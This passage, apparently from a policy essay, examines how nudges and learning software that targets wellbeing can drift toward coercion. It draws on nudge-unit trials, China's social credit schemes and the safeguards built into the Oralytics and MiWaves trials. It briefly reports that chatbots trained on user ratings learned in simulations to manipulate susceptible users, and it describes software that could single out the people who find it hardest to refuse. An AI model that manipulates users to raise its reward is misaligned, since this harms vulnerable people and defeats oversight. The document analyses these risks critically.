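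Neither side has supplied the evidence that could support its case. Suppose researchers followed 200 policy areas for ten years, and governments introduced a nudge in 100 of them. If harsher rules followed in 12 of those areas and in 8 of the others, the nudges would appear to have raised the risk by four percentage points. If a harsher rule did £50 million of harm, the expected cost of that added risk would be £2 million, and a nudge worth £10 million would still be a good idea. Whitman accepts that benefits can outweigh the risk, and in *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, the Cato Unbound essay to which Thaler was replying, he says that the slope is one drawback to weigh among others.

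The comparison would be hard to make fairly, because governments tend to use nudges on problems that already worry them, and they might have passed harsher rules on those problems anyway. Rizzo and Whitman would have to separate the effect of the nudge from the effect of that worry. To support Thaler's position, researchers would need to show that the two rates are similar, or that officials reviewing a stronger policy compare it with the situation before the first nudge and sometimes reject it.

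### A loop that keeps adding pressure

A closed loop can drift even without lobbyists or biased officials. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the effect of 1.4 percentage points, which is the average that two American nudge units achieved in their trials.

Suppose the invented city wants to raise attendance at its lunch clubs by 10 points. Each unit of pressure raises attendance by 1.4 points, and the software adds a unit every month while attendance falls clearly short of the target. The number of units it needs is

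10 / 1.4 ≈ 7

| Units of pressure | What the city adds | Total rise in attendance, in points | Points short of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A text about the club | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Weekly reminders | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | A phone call from a volunteer | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | An automatic booking, which residents can cancel by text | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | Cancellation only by phone | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | A home visit to anyone who cancels | 8.4 | 1.6 |
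| 7 | A cheaper bus pass for people who attend | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The software stops at about seven units because attendance has almost reached the target. The programme began with a text, but by this point a resident who wants to stay at home must make a phone call, turn a visitor away and pay more for the bus. The last step resembles the rewards that some Chinese cities attach to approved conduct. The council may have put it on the list as a last resort, but nothing in the target made the software treat it as one, because the target does not measure loss of choice.

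Suppose 170 of every 1,000 residents would have come to the club anyway. The seven units of pressure bring in another 98, and the remaining 732 receive the full pressure and still don't come. That group will include the people with the best reasons to refuse, such as those who find crowded rooms exhausting.

The software also applies more pressure when its methods work badly. If each unit raised attendance by only 0.7 points, it would need about 14. If the units had no effect, it would keep adding them until it ran out of options. The effects of real interventions wouldn't simply add up, since a fourth reminder probably achieves less than the first, but weaker effects would still lead to more pressure.

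With a cap of two units, attendance would rise by 2.8 points and the system would miss its target every month. The council would then have to lower the target, improve the clubs or raise the cap. Raising the cap would put more pressure on residents, but the council would have chosen to do it.

The council could instead include a penalty for pressure in the target. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 points for the first unit, 0.8 for the second, 1.2 for the third and so on, because each step is harder to refuse than the one before. The software would add a unit only if the gain of 1.4 points exceeded the penalty. It would stop after the phone call, since the automatic booking would carry a penalty of 1.6. The penalties for all seven units would have totaled 11.2 points, more than the total gain of 9.8.

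The penalty has to rise with each step. At a flat 1 point per unit, every unit would be worth adding and the software would still reach seven, while at a flat 1.5 points it wouldn't send even the first text. Somebody also has to choose the numbers, and staff could quietly change them later. Lowering the penalty from 0.4 to 0.3 points per step would be enough to add the automatic booking.

A penalty that rises with the burden on residents applies a version of Thaler's advice, since the software then judges each step on its merits, including that burden. Without the penalty, the software intervenes more forcefully when it misses a goal, much as Rizzo and Whitman expect governments to do.

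### What nudge units did with small effects

Government nudge units provide a test of whether people escalate when mild methods achieve little. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analysed 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every eligible trial from two of the largest units in the United States. The nudges were mostly letters, emails and other messages encouraging people to do things such as pay a bill or get a vaccination. On average, they raised the share of people who did so by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

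DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by the small size of many published trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. An earlier version of their study, *RCTs to Scale* (2020), notes that academic researchers more often met people in person, while the units relied more on letters and emails.

The earlier version also shows how small trials inflate published results. The typical nudge in the journals was tried on 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the units. A trial of 484 people could reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 points or more, which implies that a result had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge truly raised take-up by 1.4 points, such a trial would find a significant benefit only if chance made the effect look about three times as large. DellaVigna and Linos estimated a probability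 of only about 0.1 that researchers would write up and publish a trial without a significant result.

This matters for drift because published results influence what people expect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the units' average effect, the median answer was 4 points, although people who worked on nudges for a living came much closer to the actual figure, at 1.95. A council that read only the journals might set a 10-point target, believing that one good nudge would achieve most of it, when the loop in the example would need seven nudges to reach it.

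An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile, since an extra message costs almost nothing. But the low cost also removes a reason to limit how many people receive one. If the city texted all 20,000 older residents and attendance rose by 1.4 points, 280 more people would come to a lunch club, and the text would make no difference to whether the other 19,720 came.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, contacted the city departments behind 73 nudge trials in 30 American cities to find out what happened afterwards. The nudges had raised the targeted behaviour by an average of 1.9 percentage points, but the departments later used the tested nudge in only 27% of cases. Good results made surprisingly little difference to adoption, since cities adopted 30% of the nudges with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had seemed to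 backfire.

Whether the city had already been sending a similar letter or email before the trial mattered most. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but when the trial introduced a new message, they went on using it in only 6 of 52. The cities that dropped these new messages stopped sending anything, rather than replacing them with stronger ones. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia, because somebody has to arrange a new mailing, whereas changing the wording of an existing one is easy.

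In this study, cities mostly stopped sending messages that had small effects, though they sometimes carried on as before. That counts against the idea that officials naturally escalate. However, the study tracked only messages, so it would have missed a department that replaced reminder letters with higher fines. Most of the trials also dealt with bills, forms and recruitment, where officials may feel less urge to improve people's lives than they would in a wellbeing programme.

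Inertia would probably keep a closed loop running, because the software sends the next message unless somebody intervenes. This can be an advantage. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 0.9 points, and would have improved them by 2.7 if they had adopted every effective nudge. Software that kept whatever worked might have captured much of the difference. But it would also lack the delays and forgotten mailings that seem to have kept these cities from going further.

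### Whether nudges get in the way of reform

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein have almost the opposite worry, that governments use nudges in place of stronger policies. In *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), they distinguish policies that help individuals do better under society's existing rules (the "i-frame") from policies that change the rules (the "s-frame"). After about two decades of trying to help individuals save, lose weight and use less energy, they concluded that many problems persist because companies profit from the current rules and resist changing them. Such companies like to talk about personal responsibility, and research on nudges has unintentionally helped them. Chater and Loewenstein extended the argument in their book *It's on You* (2026).

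In the invented city, older people might be lonely because the council cut the evening buses. The software can choose only among interventions aimed at individuals, so it could send better messages every month but couldn't restore a bus route. If its reports kept showing small improvements, councillors might feel they were already dealing with the problem.

Experiments on whether nudges reduce support for reform have had mixed results. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less willing to introduce a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that made green energy the default. One of its experiments involved people who worked on policy. Hagmann and colleagues suggest the nudge gave people false hope of a painless solution. According to CHIBE's *Why Fixing Systems Matters More Than Fixing People*, Loewenstein told a seminar in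 January 2026 that the effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve. He concluded that governments can use nudges alongside reform if they don't oversell them.

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no such effect in Iran or Australia. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies. Some saw mostly lifestyle changes, such as using less energy at home, while others saw mostly government measures or an equal mix. In the second, about 625 Australians saw only one kind of policy or did a science quiz instead. People in every group supported government action about equally and considered it more effective than individual action.

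The two studies may not conflict. Hagmann and colleagues offered people a nudge as an alternative to a tax, which encourages them to choose the cheaper option, whereas Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate a list. A council with a limited budget is closer to the first situation. But both studies surveyed opinions, and neither shows that a government dropped a reform because it had a nudge.

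Thaler and Sunstein think Chater and Loewenstein's concern is misplaced or exaggerated. Other critics warn that a bad regulation can do far more damage than a bad nudge. Chater and Loewenstein agree that this risk calls for caution, and they want democratic debate to settle how far governments should restrict people's choices.

Their prediction is hard to reconcile with Rizzo and Whitman's, since a nudge cannot make the same stronger policy both more and less likely overall. The carbon tax experiments are weak evidence against the slippery slope, because the mild option reduced support for the tougher one. The test is indirect, though, because a carbon tax protects other people, while Rizzo and Whitman are concerned with rules that protect people from themselves. Both fears could also come true at once in a closed loop, if software put increasing pressure on residents while the council delayed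 restoring the buses.

### Nudges that change for each person

The nudges in the American trials were usually fixed letters, which anyone could read and judge for fairness. In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that nudges based on large amounts of data, which she called "hypernudges", work differently. Software can tailor the options each person sees to what is known about them, then keep adjusting them based on how that person and others respond. She considered such nudges more powerful than fixed ones and harder to notice.

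Automatic tailoring brought only small gains on India's Kilkari phone service and in the early results of the Jordanian job-search experiment. Both systems chose among a few simple options, whereas a chatbot that writes a new message for each person has many more. In simulations, chatbots trained on user ratings learned to manipulate users, but only those who were susceptible. Neither field experiment allowed the software to make refusal harder, so they don't show whether a personalised system would drift towards pressure.

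Personalisation would certainly make drift harder to see. Suppose the city caps pressure at an average of two units per resident. The software could meet the cap by giving 800 of every 1,000 residents one unit and the other 200 six units each:

(800 × 1 + 200 × 6) / 1,000 = 2

The council's dashboard would show an average of two, even though one resident in five was receiving home visits after cancelling a booking they had not made themselves. If the software had learned that people who find it hardest to say no respond best to pressure, those 200 residents might be the ones it had singled out. Their neighbours would have received only a text, so they would have no reason to complain.

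Thaler's approach depends on someone being able to review a proposal before it takes effect, but here there may be no single proposal. The ranking rule might stay the same all year while the pressure on a particular widow doubled. To notice this, the council would have to record how often the system contacts each person and what they must do to refuse, then check whether the most heavily pressed tenth of residents are under more pressure than the same group was a year earlier.

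## What China's city scoring schemes show

Auditors looking for drift need records from more than one year, and China's city scoring schemes provide some such records. A few dozen Chinese cities give residents points for approved conduct, and some also deduct points for misconduct. Many publish their rules, so researchers could track the rules as they multiplied and as the central government later cut them back.

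The schemes contain only part of a closed loop, since most cities make no predictions and officials, rather than software, change the rules. Their target is lawful and "trustworthy" conduct, which may have little to do with wellbeing.

### Four kinds of social credit

China has no single score that rates every citizen, and the government never planned one, according to *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the Berlin research institute MERICS. The term "social credit" covers several separate arrangements. The table uses the four categories from *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary by Stanford University's SCCEI of a 2024 study by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas.

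| Kind | Who runs it | What it records | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and government agencies | Serious breaches of the law, mostly unpaid court judgments | Bans on flying, buying property or using private schools |
| Financial credit records | The central bank | Loans and repayments | Trouble borrowing |
| Commercial scores | Technology companies such as Alibaba | Customers' data, used to predict creditworthiness | Better terms for trusted customers |
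| City schemes | City governments | Everyday conduct as well as legal records | Small rewards and, in some cities, penalties |

The blacklists, which involve no score, have the harshest effects. Courts put nearly 13 million people on the main blacklist between 2013 and the end of 2018, according to The Wire China, an online business magazine. In 28 model cities, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the population.

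Few Chinese cities score their residents. SCCEI counts 19 out of about 330, while *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) found 56 schemes, one of which covers a whole province. The counts probably differ because the lower one includes only schemes that combine rewards with punishments. The higher one also includes smaller cities, schemes that offer only rewards and a few that had no clear scoring method yet. On either count, more than nine in ten cities have no such scheme.

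### One city's 389 rules

Liu and Rona-Tas studied a city of a million people in north-eastern China, which they call Meritown. They analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

Meritown starts every adult with 1,000 points, which earns an A on an eight-grade scale from AAA to D. Of its 389 rules, 124 add points and 265 deduct them. The traffic police, banks and other bodies supply records, and staff of village and neighbourhood committees report everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents with the top grade get perks such as a discount on heating, while the police monitor those with a D. Residents can appeal online. The table shows some of the rules.

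| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping with disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while employed as a public school teacher | −20 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |

Because all the points go into one total, a resident who has abused a family member and volunteered for 300 hours has 1,000 points, the same as someone who has done neither. Bankruptcy, which may be nobody's fault, carries the same penalty as the abuse.

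Any scheme that adds up points for different kinds of acts creates exchange rates of this kind. Meritown's 124 rewards and 265 penalties form 32,860 pairs of a good act and a bad one, and officials can't have considered more than a few of them. A person who reads the file can still see that volunteering doesn't make up for violence. Software designed to raise the city's average score would count 300 more hours of volunteering as equal to preventing one case of abuse, and it would probably concentrate on volunteering because that is easier to arrange.

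Meritown's score doesn't replace the criminal law, and a court can still convict someone who has volunteered. The city also limits offsetting for 71 severe offences, which lower a person's grade immediately. A drunk-driving conviction takes someone from AAA to B, however many points they have. This is a little like the minimum thresholds that Ruan and colleagues proposed for measures of wellbeing.

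Points can also change what an act reveals about a person. Since 2020, Meritown's public servants have had to earn bonus points every year by volunteering to stay eligible for promotion, so they may volunteer out of ambition as much as public spirit. Chen and Grossklags report that in Yiwu a donation of 3,000 yuan (about $415) earns two points, enough to offset ignoring two traffic signals. They argue that this favours the rich, who can pay to repair their scores.

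### Expansion

The growth of social credit in the 2010s looks fairly similar to paternalistic drift, because nobody decided on it as a whole. In 2014 the central government issued a broad outline and left cities to work out the details. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, began scoring its 738,000 residents that year. By 2019 it was deducting 5 points for jaywalking, 10 for an extravagant wedding and 50 for spreading negative information on the messaging app WeChat. The researcher Adam Knight told The Wire China that legal scholars and policymakers were "horrified", because much of this conduct was legal. Liu and Rona-Tas don't name the city they call Meritown, so it may be Rongcheng rather than an independent example.

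Officials extended the schemes quickly during the Covid pandemic. Meritown added its rules on masks and disease control. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient, according to MERICS. Officials made these decisions deliberately, so the changes count as drift only in the sense that a framework meant to build trust in business had become a way to enforce whatever was urgent.

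Hangzhou came closest to scoring wellbeing. During the pandemic, it proposed replacing its health code, a phone-based pass, with a rating from 0 to 100 for how healthily each resident lived. Sleeping for 7.5 hours would have added 1 point, while drinking 200 millilitres of alcohol would have subtracted 1.5 and smoking five cigarettes would have subtracted 3. All three habits correlate with health, and changing some of them would probably improve it. But the city would have moved from controlling an infection to supervising residents' everyday habits. It dropped the idea within four days after a public outcry.

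Two other findings from Meritown are troubling, but they don't show that pressure increased over time, because the scheme may have had these features from the beginning. Two thirds of its political offences involve petitioning the local government, which the law allows but officials often discourage. These rules show officials using the score to protect themselves from complaints. The rulebook is also biased against rural residents, who face 28% of the penalties and get 6% of the opportunities for rewards, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. The percentages describe the rules, not how many points people lost.

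### Retreat

From 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a series of documents that restricted what cities could record and required a legal basis for penalties. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and stopped penalising people for low scores. In a report last updated in May 2022, MERICS found that cities had either ended or made voluntary the pilots that used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires. Some ideas were never put into practice. Weihai left jaywalking and parking fees out of its scores, and Suzhou did not carry out its plan to penalise video gamers.

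Few residents joined the voluntary schemes. About 5% of residents had activated an account in Xiamen, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou. An account published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, compares the early scores in Xiamen and Fuzhou to a loyalty scheme. Residents with high scores got discounts and could use services such as public bicycles without a deposit, while those with low scores faced no direct punishment.

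Rongcheng's retreat counts against the idea that mild schemes inevitably become harsher. But the conditions that allowed it may not exist in a wellbeing system run by software. Rongcheng had written its rules down, so lawyers could compare them with the law, and a higher authority could overrule the city. If software had instead learned to treat jaywalkers a little worse each month, the lawyers would have had no written rule to compare with the law.

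The retreat may also be less complete than MERICS suggests. Chen and Grossklags, who collected their documents in 2024, class participation as compulsory because the schemes cover adults who live and work in a city. Changde's 2022 rules still deducted 30 points for breaking a public smoking ban. Both accounts could be right if cities score all adults but only those who sign up can use their scores. Chen and Grossklags agree that personal schemes now focus on rewards and often mention no penalty for a low score, although they warn that some rules may be unpublished.

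### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The central government has since confirmed the retreat in general terms. *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), issued by the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, lets places that are ready evaluate individuals' credit, but only as a reference for rewarding trustworthy people. It forbids using private information or information unrelated to credit, and requires any measure that takes away rights or adds duties to be based on a law or regulation.

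Two national lists support these limits. According to the National Development and Reform Commission, the 2025 catalogue of public credit information has 13 categories, and public bodies may not put anything else in credit records unless the law or central policy allows it. GMT8 Press's *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reports that the government reissued the catalogue in April 2026 with a list of 14 permitted penalties.

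Cities can still set some penalties, because a local regulation can provide the legal basis. The city of Chaoyang passed one in June 2026, and the province's legislature approved it in July. The *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (2026) define social credit as keeping one's legal and contractual obligations, which would not obviously cover an extravagant wedding. There is still no national law to settle such questions. A draft existed by 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

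Limits on penalties also leave rewards free to grow. In its 2025–2027 action plan for city credit work, Xiamen's municipal government plans to extend the uses of its personal "Egret score". It will try replacing deposits with credit in subsidised rental housing and extend credit-based payment from outpatient care to hospital stays. These changes could help people who have little cash, but they also put people who stay out of the scheme or have low scores at a greater disadvantage. Having to pay a bicycle deposit is a nuisance, but a poor family might struggle to find a deposit for a flat or a hospital bed. A voluntary scheme can therefore become harder to refuse even if officials add no penalties. An auditor who looked only for new penalties would miss this, so it would be better to track what a resident without a score has to pay.

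### Little computation, so far

Most of the schemes need very little computing. Chen and Grossklags examined four personal schemes and found that Yiwu and Changde simply add and subtract points. Hangzhou is presumed to use a more complex model, which it tests in a big data laboratory but doesn't disclose. Chen and Grossklags could learn little about Hainan's method. MERICS found that the wider system often relied on Excel spreadsheets and WeChat, and that departments struggled to share data.

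Changde's rules are simple enough that residents can see what loses them points and plan around it, which is fair to them but also lets them game the score. Residents of Hangzhou can't do this as easily, and Chen and Grossklags suggest that some cities may keep their methods vague so that people behave cautiously in everything they do. In a system meant to improve wellbeing, that caution would itself be a harm.

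IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports on an October 2026 paper by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University. Lin argues that AI could help officials see what citizens need, but that without strict limits it could turn the rating system from a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. As an example of a useful system, Lin cites a platform in Anhui province that combines government databases to find people on low incomes who may need welfare. The paper is a legal argument and doesn't measure how well such systems work.

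The more intrusive proposals come from policing and security, which are largely separate from social credit. According to China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026), a 2025 patent from Guizhou Normal University describes using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports of people's personality traits and long-term emotional states. The patent doesn't show that anyone has built the system, but it illustrates how data about people's moods, which a wellbeing programme would also collect, could be used for policing or security.

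### Cities with scores of their own

The central government also scores the cities, which is closer to a complete loop than the scoring of residents. Chen and Grossklags describe how a national centre scores each city from 0 to 100 every month, using 35 indicators. It ranks 36 large cities in one group and 261 others in a second, and publishes only the top 20 of the first and the top 50 of the second. Cities can earn up to 28 points for collecting credit data accurately and securely. Another 53 depend on how they use credit information, mainly about companies. The indicators place no particular emphasis on scoring residents, which may help explain why so few cities have built elaborate schemes for it. National policy has the same priority. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes a new framework for evaluating companies.

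Xiamen's plan requires a monthly cycle of analysis, feedback and improvement for the indicators behind the city's score. It also proposes an AI model that would warn officials of changes and advise them on how to raise that score.

Goodhart's law applies to cities as well as people. Xiamen aims to reduce the share of companies and other bodies on the lists of serious offenders. It could do that by getting companies to obey the law, by helping them clear their records or by listing fewer of them, and nobody could tell from the share alone which had happened. There are older signs that cities try to impress their superiors. MERICS found that many model cities claimed to have collected over a billion pieces of information but produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. Genia Kostka, a political scientist who studied 62 pilot projects, told The Wire China that the schemes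 were almost a "symbolic display" for higher levels of government.

The national centre has tried to prevent some of this by deducting many points from cities that falsify material or stretch credit measures beyond their proper use. The second deduction resembles the penalty for pressure that the invented city could add to its target, because overreach then hurts the officials who would otherwise gain from it. Chen and Grossklags don't report whether this deduction has made cities more restrained.

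### Effects on residents

There is fairly good evidence on how the schemes work, but very weak evidence on their effects. None of this research measures whether a city score makes people behave or live better. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed rules and interviewed people. Chen and Grossklags analysed public documents, and they write that a comprehensive study of the effects on Chinese society still has to be done.

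Opinion surveys don't show how the schemes affected wellbeing either. People with more income and education tend to approve of social credit more, but approval of a policy is different from wellbeing, as it was for Project Cyberfolk's dial. In a survey by a *China Youth Daily* research centre, which MERICS cites, 83.9% of respondents feared being blacklisted without their knowledge. That suggests a possible harm, but the finding concerns blacklists rather than city scores, and it doesn't show how much the fear affected people's lives.

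Comparing wellbeing in cities with and without a scheme would be a poor test of the schemes' effect. The schemes are concentrated in the richer east of the country, so income could explain a difference in wellbeing. Low take-up also makes any effect harder to detect. If a scheme raised life satisfaction by 0.2 points among the 5% of residents who used it, the city's average would rise by only 0.01 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 2 points, the rule of thumb for sample sizes implies that researchers would need to survey about 640,000 people in each group to detect that rise. A city could learn more by offering a new reward to randomly chosen users first.

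China's central bank may have accidentally created a better opportunity to study how a bad record affects a person's life, although it involves credit records and not city scores. *Central Bank Announces One-Time Credit Repair Policy* (He, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the bank promised to stop displaying overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan each if people repaid them by the end of March 2026. People with overdue debts slightly below that limit should be much like those with debts slightly above it, so researchers could estimate the effect of a bad credit record by following both groups.

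## Controls built into the loop

China's central government restrained its cities by limiting what they could record and punish. Designers of a closed loop can build similar limits into the system, along with tests of whether it helps. Two small American health trials, Oralytics and MiWaves, used several of these controls. Their software measured people's behaviour, chose when to send them messages and learned from the results. Both trials therefore contained a complete loop, though neither targeted wellbeing. Amsterdam tried other safeguards on a welfare fraud model, which made predictions and selected people but left any changes to staff.

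### Testing a target before using it

Before making lunch club attendance the target, the hypothetical city could test whether attending improves people's lives. It could encourage randomly chosen residents to attend and compare their life satisfaction with that of a control group.

The encouragement has to be strong. Suppose going to the club raises a person's life satisfaction by 0.5 points. A text that increases attendance by 1.4 percentage points, the average effect of the American nudge units' messages, would then raise average satisfaction by 0.014 × 0.5, or 0.007 points. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need about 1.3 million people in each group to detect that. If volunteers walked people from their homes to the club, attendance might rise by 40 percentage points and average satisfaction by 0.2 points, which a trial with 1,600 people in each group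 could detect. The council would still have to assume that residents who come because of a text benefit as much as those who come with a volunteer, although for some people the walk may help more than the club.

Such a trial can delay a launch by months, so designers may be tempted to skip it. MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, but its software received a reward when people used the app. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, write that the trial assumed more engagement would lead to less cannabis use. All 122 participants got the app, so the trial had no control group to show whether using it had that effect. ARMMAN also began using listening time to guide its decisions before anyone had shown that a little more listening improved mothers' health.

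### A permanent control group

A permanent control group consists of randomly chosen people who answer the same surveys as everyone else but never receive anything from the system. The difference between them and other residents shows the system's total effect to date. A trial before launch can't show what the system will do after 40 updates. Comparing each update with the previous version may also miss a problem, since residents might resent the combined changes even if they barely noticed each one.

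For a yes-or-no outcome, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level requires about

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

people in each group, where *p* is the share who would have the outcome anyway and δ is the effect. Suppose 17.5% of residents would go to a lunch club without the system, and it adds 1.4 percentage points:

16 × 0.175 × 0.825 / 0.014² ≈ 11,800

The two groups would need about 23,600 people, but the city has only 20,000 residents over 70. The table shows what smaller groups can detect.

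| Who takes part | Control group | Everyone else | Smallest effect the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city, with half held back | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 points |
| The city, with a tenth held back | 2,000 | 18,000 | 2.5 points |
| A town with 3,000 older residents, with half held back | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3.9 points |
| A minority of 1,000 people, with half held back | 500 | 500 | 6.8 points |
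| A minority of 1,000 people, with a tenth held back | 100 | 900 | 11.3 points |

Asking the same people repeatedly reduces the number of participants needed, but each new answer adds less information than the first because it partly repeats earlier ones. If a person's monthly answers have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a year of them reduces the number needed in each group from 11,800 to about 6,400.

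Eight towns with 3,000 older residents each could get enough people by running the same system and pooling their results. But the pooled result would be an average, which could hide harm in one town if the other seven benefited. Minorities within a city face the same problem. If the system lowered attendance among a minority of 1,000 people by five percentage points, a control group of 100 would probably miss it. The council could put a larger share of that minority in the control group, but then more of its members would go without help. It could also interview some of them, because a small sample is enough to learn, for example, that the texts arrive in a language people can't read.

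Whether it is fair to withhold help depends partly on how much there is. The city has 300 visits a month, so most residents will wait anyway, and a lottery is a reasonable way to decide who waits. Texts are almost free, so scarcity can't justify withholding them. But if texts raise lunch club attendance by 1.4 percentage points, withholding them from 2,000 people means that about 28 fewer people attend. That seems a small loss to accept to find out whether the system works, and the control group avoids any harm the system does.

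The justification weakens once there is good evidence of a large benefit. The council could then give everyone the established version and test only changes to it, but it could no longer measure the system's total effect. It could instead replace a quarter of the control group each year, so that nobody waited longer than four years, but it would then learn nothing about effects that take a decade to appear. The council should help anyone in danger, whichever group they are in.

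### Results the software never sees

The council will learn little from a control group if it compares only attendance, which the software is built to raise. An independent organisation could ask random samples of both groups about their lives and keep the answers out of the data that trains the software. Facebook got this kind of warning from its own surveys in 2018, when many users said their feeds had got worse under the new engagement target.

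Staff can weaken this check without meaning to. If managers try 20 versions of the software and keep the one with the best survey results, they have made the survey a target, and the winner will look better than it is. They could avoid this by using half of the respondents to choose a version and the other half to judge it.

Anderson and colleagues propose training chatbots on follow-up surveys, but a company that did this could no longer use the same answers as an independent check. They also acknowledge that results become sparser and noisier as the delay grows, while training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful.

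Long-run results may therefore be more useful for occasional decisions, such as whether to expand a programme. A government that waited two years before expanding the American cash payments would have seen the gain in mental health disappear. But if a programme does work, waiting loses the wellbeing that expansion would have produced. In the earlier example, 300 visits produced 30 WELLBYs, so a council that waited a year before doubling its 300 monthly visits would lose 360 WELLBYs, worth about £4.7 million. Expanding in stages would reduce that loss.

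### Limits in Oralytics and MiWaves

Oralytics encouraged people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Electric toothbrushes recorded their brushing, and a bandit algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each patient a message.

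The designers let the software decide only whether to send a message. A separate program picked the wording at random from a prepared set. The software couldn't change the timing. According to *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), participants gave their usual brushing times before the trial, and these stayed fixed. A fixed time may be wrong for someone whose routine changes, but it prevents software from learning to message people when they are least able to resist.

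The chance of sending a message at each decision had to stay between 20% and 80%, so over 140 decisions a person could expect between 28 and 112 messages. The researchers set these limits mainly so that they could measure the messages' effect. Because of the lower limit, the software had to keep sending some messages even after it learned that they were useless. For example, morning messages did nothing for people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had recently received several messages and had opened the app the day before.

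The target also included a penalty for sending too many messages:

reward = seconds of brushing − cost of the message

Staying silent carried no penalty. A message was penalized if the person was already brushing well and had recently received many messages. Another penalty applied to a message whenever recent messages passed a set threshold. This is a working example of the penalty for pressure that the invented city could use, although its purpose here was to keep later messages effective.

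Both trials also monitored how often participants received messages. MiWaves automatically emailed staff if anyone received messages at more than 80% of the decision times in a week. Oralytics staff checked manually for anyone who had received a message at every decision time for a week, or at none. Neither trial found any such cases. That is reassuring about MiWaves, but the Oralytics check would not have flagged someone who received 13 of the 14 possible messages in a week.

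The monitoring mostly caught ordinary software failures, for which the teams had prepared fallbacks.

| What went wrong | People affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Oralytics algorithm went down for two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024 | 23, then 24 | Phones followed the last schedule they had saved |
| The Oralytics algorithm couldn't read its own database, on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | It sent messages at random, with a 50% chance each time |
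| Oralytics app data didn't arrive, once for six days and once for two | 1 each time | The algorithm left the affected data out of its weekly update |
| Staff removed fraudulent MiWaves participants, but the algorithm kept them on its list | Not reported | Some people got decisions meant for others, until staff fixed the error within a day |

Some failures got past the automatic checks. An error in saving data made the records of 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants unusable. In another case, a separate program sent out blank schedules, and staff happened to notice that only a few people had any messages scheduled.

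These accounts show that a small team can keep a learning system within its limits and recover quickly when it breaks. Neither trial shows whether its intervention made anyone better off, because every participant received it. The Oralytics team planned a randomised controlled trial for its second phase. A more intrusive system would need different fallbacks. A random reminder to brush your teeth is harmless, but if the city's software failed, sending nobody would be safer than sending volunteers to random homes.

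### Slower updates and a record of each one

If software revises its rule every night, nobody has time to check one version before the next replaces it. Oralytics updated weekly and MiWaves daily. Rules for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health also required the Oralytics team to register its algorithm before the trial. The software could then adjust the numbers in its model, but the team could not casually change how the software learned.

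A useful record contains more than the decisions. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) lists what Oralytics saved, including the probability of each action, every change to the code and the seeds that determined its random choices. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend saving enough to replay any decision and confirm that the same inputs produce the same result. They also advise testing algorithms on simulated people modelled on earlier data before using them with real people. All this takes storage and staff time, and the saved records form a detailed file on each person that the organisation has to protect.

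The Oralytics record allowed Trella and colleagues to check whether the software had learned anything. Its estimates seemed increasingly to show that morning messages helped people who brushed for only about 28 seconds, had received several messages and had not opened the app. The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times with messages that had no effect on such people, and the same pattern appeared by chance. The evidence of learning held up for evening messages to poor brushers who had received few messages. Without this check, a team could have built the morning pattern into the next version as a rule.

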